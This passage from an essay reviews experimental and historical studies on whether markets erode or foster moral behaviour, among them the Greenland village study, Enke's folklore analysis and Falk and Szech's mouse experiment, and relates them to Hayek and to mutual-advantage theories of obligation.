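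Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) removed some of these difficulties in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*. They studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents work for wages and buy their food while their neighbours live more from hunting and fishing. They compared people within the same village to set aside differences between communities. In experiments where people could break a rule, those who took part in the market behaved more morally towards anonymous others. They were also more universalist, treating fellow villagers and outsiders alike, whereas those outside the market behaved better towards fellow villagers. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for income, childhood, family structure and contact with the wider world. However, people choose whether to work for wages, and more universalist people may be more willing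 to do so.

In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Those that had used money and traded with other communities were more likely to tell stories about kindness, trust, moral feelings such as guilt, and values that apply to everybody. To check whether markets had caused this, he compared neighbouring societies, and also looked at societies near old trade routes or in regions where varied land gave people different goods to exchange. The results suggest that markets had some influence. But a tale in which a merchant keeps his word doesn't prove that merchants did so, since people might have told it because they worried about being cheated.

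In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech inferred from an experiment that markets erode moral values. They offered people in Germany €10 if they would let a healthy young mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the researchers paid for the survivors' care. When people decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In another condition, a buyer and a seller could split €20 by making a deal that killed the mouse, and 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76 per cent did. Falk and Szech suggested that this might be because traders share the guilt and see others making the same deal.

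Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) repeated the comparison in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* They found the same gap, but noticed that traders had many rounds in which to decide, while people on their own decided only once. When people without a market also faced the choice repeatedly, they became less moral in the same way, so repetition rather than trading explained the erosion. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 experiments designed by different research teams, and found that competition made people behave slightly worse on average.

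These findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Henrich and his colleagues, and the researchers in Greenland, measured how people treat a stranger who will get part of the money or lose it. Falk and Szech measured what two people will allow to happen to a third party who has no say in their deal. Markets may teach people to be fair to the strangers they deal with without making them any more concerned about third parties. The importer can become scrupulously honest with growers in Yemen and still ignore a village whose water his supplier pollutes.

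The evidence gives some support to Hayek's account of how people came to treat strangers decently, but less to the theory that obligation comes from mutual advantage. Someone who gives half her money to an anonymous partner in the dictator game can expect nothing in return, so she is not keeping a profitable agreement. If market life made her fairer, it taught her a habit that now costs her money, and self-interest gives her no more reason to keep it than it gives people to cooperate in one-off experiments. No experiment on trade has yet tested whether the habit extends to someone like the child in Yemen, who is far away, poor and not a party to any deal.
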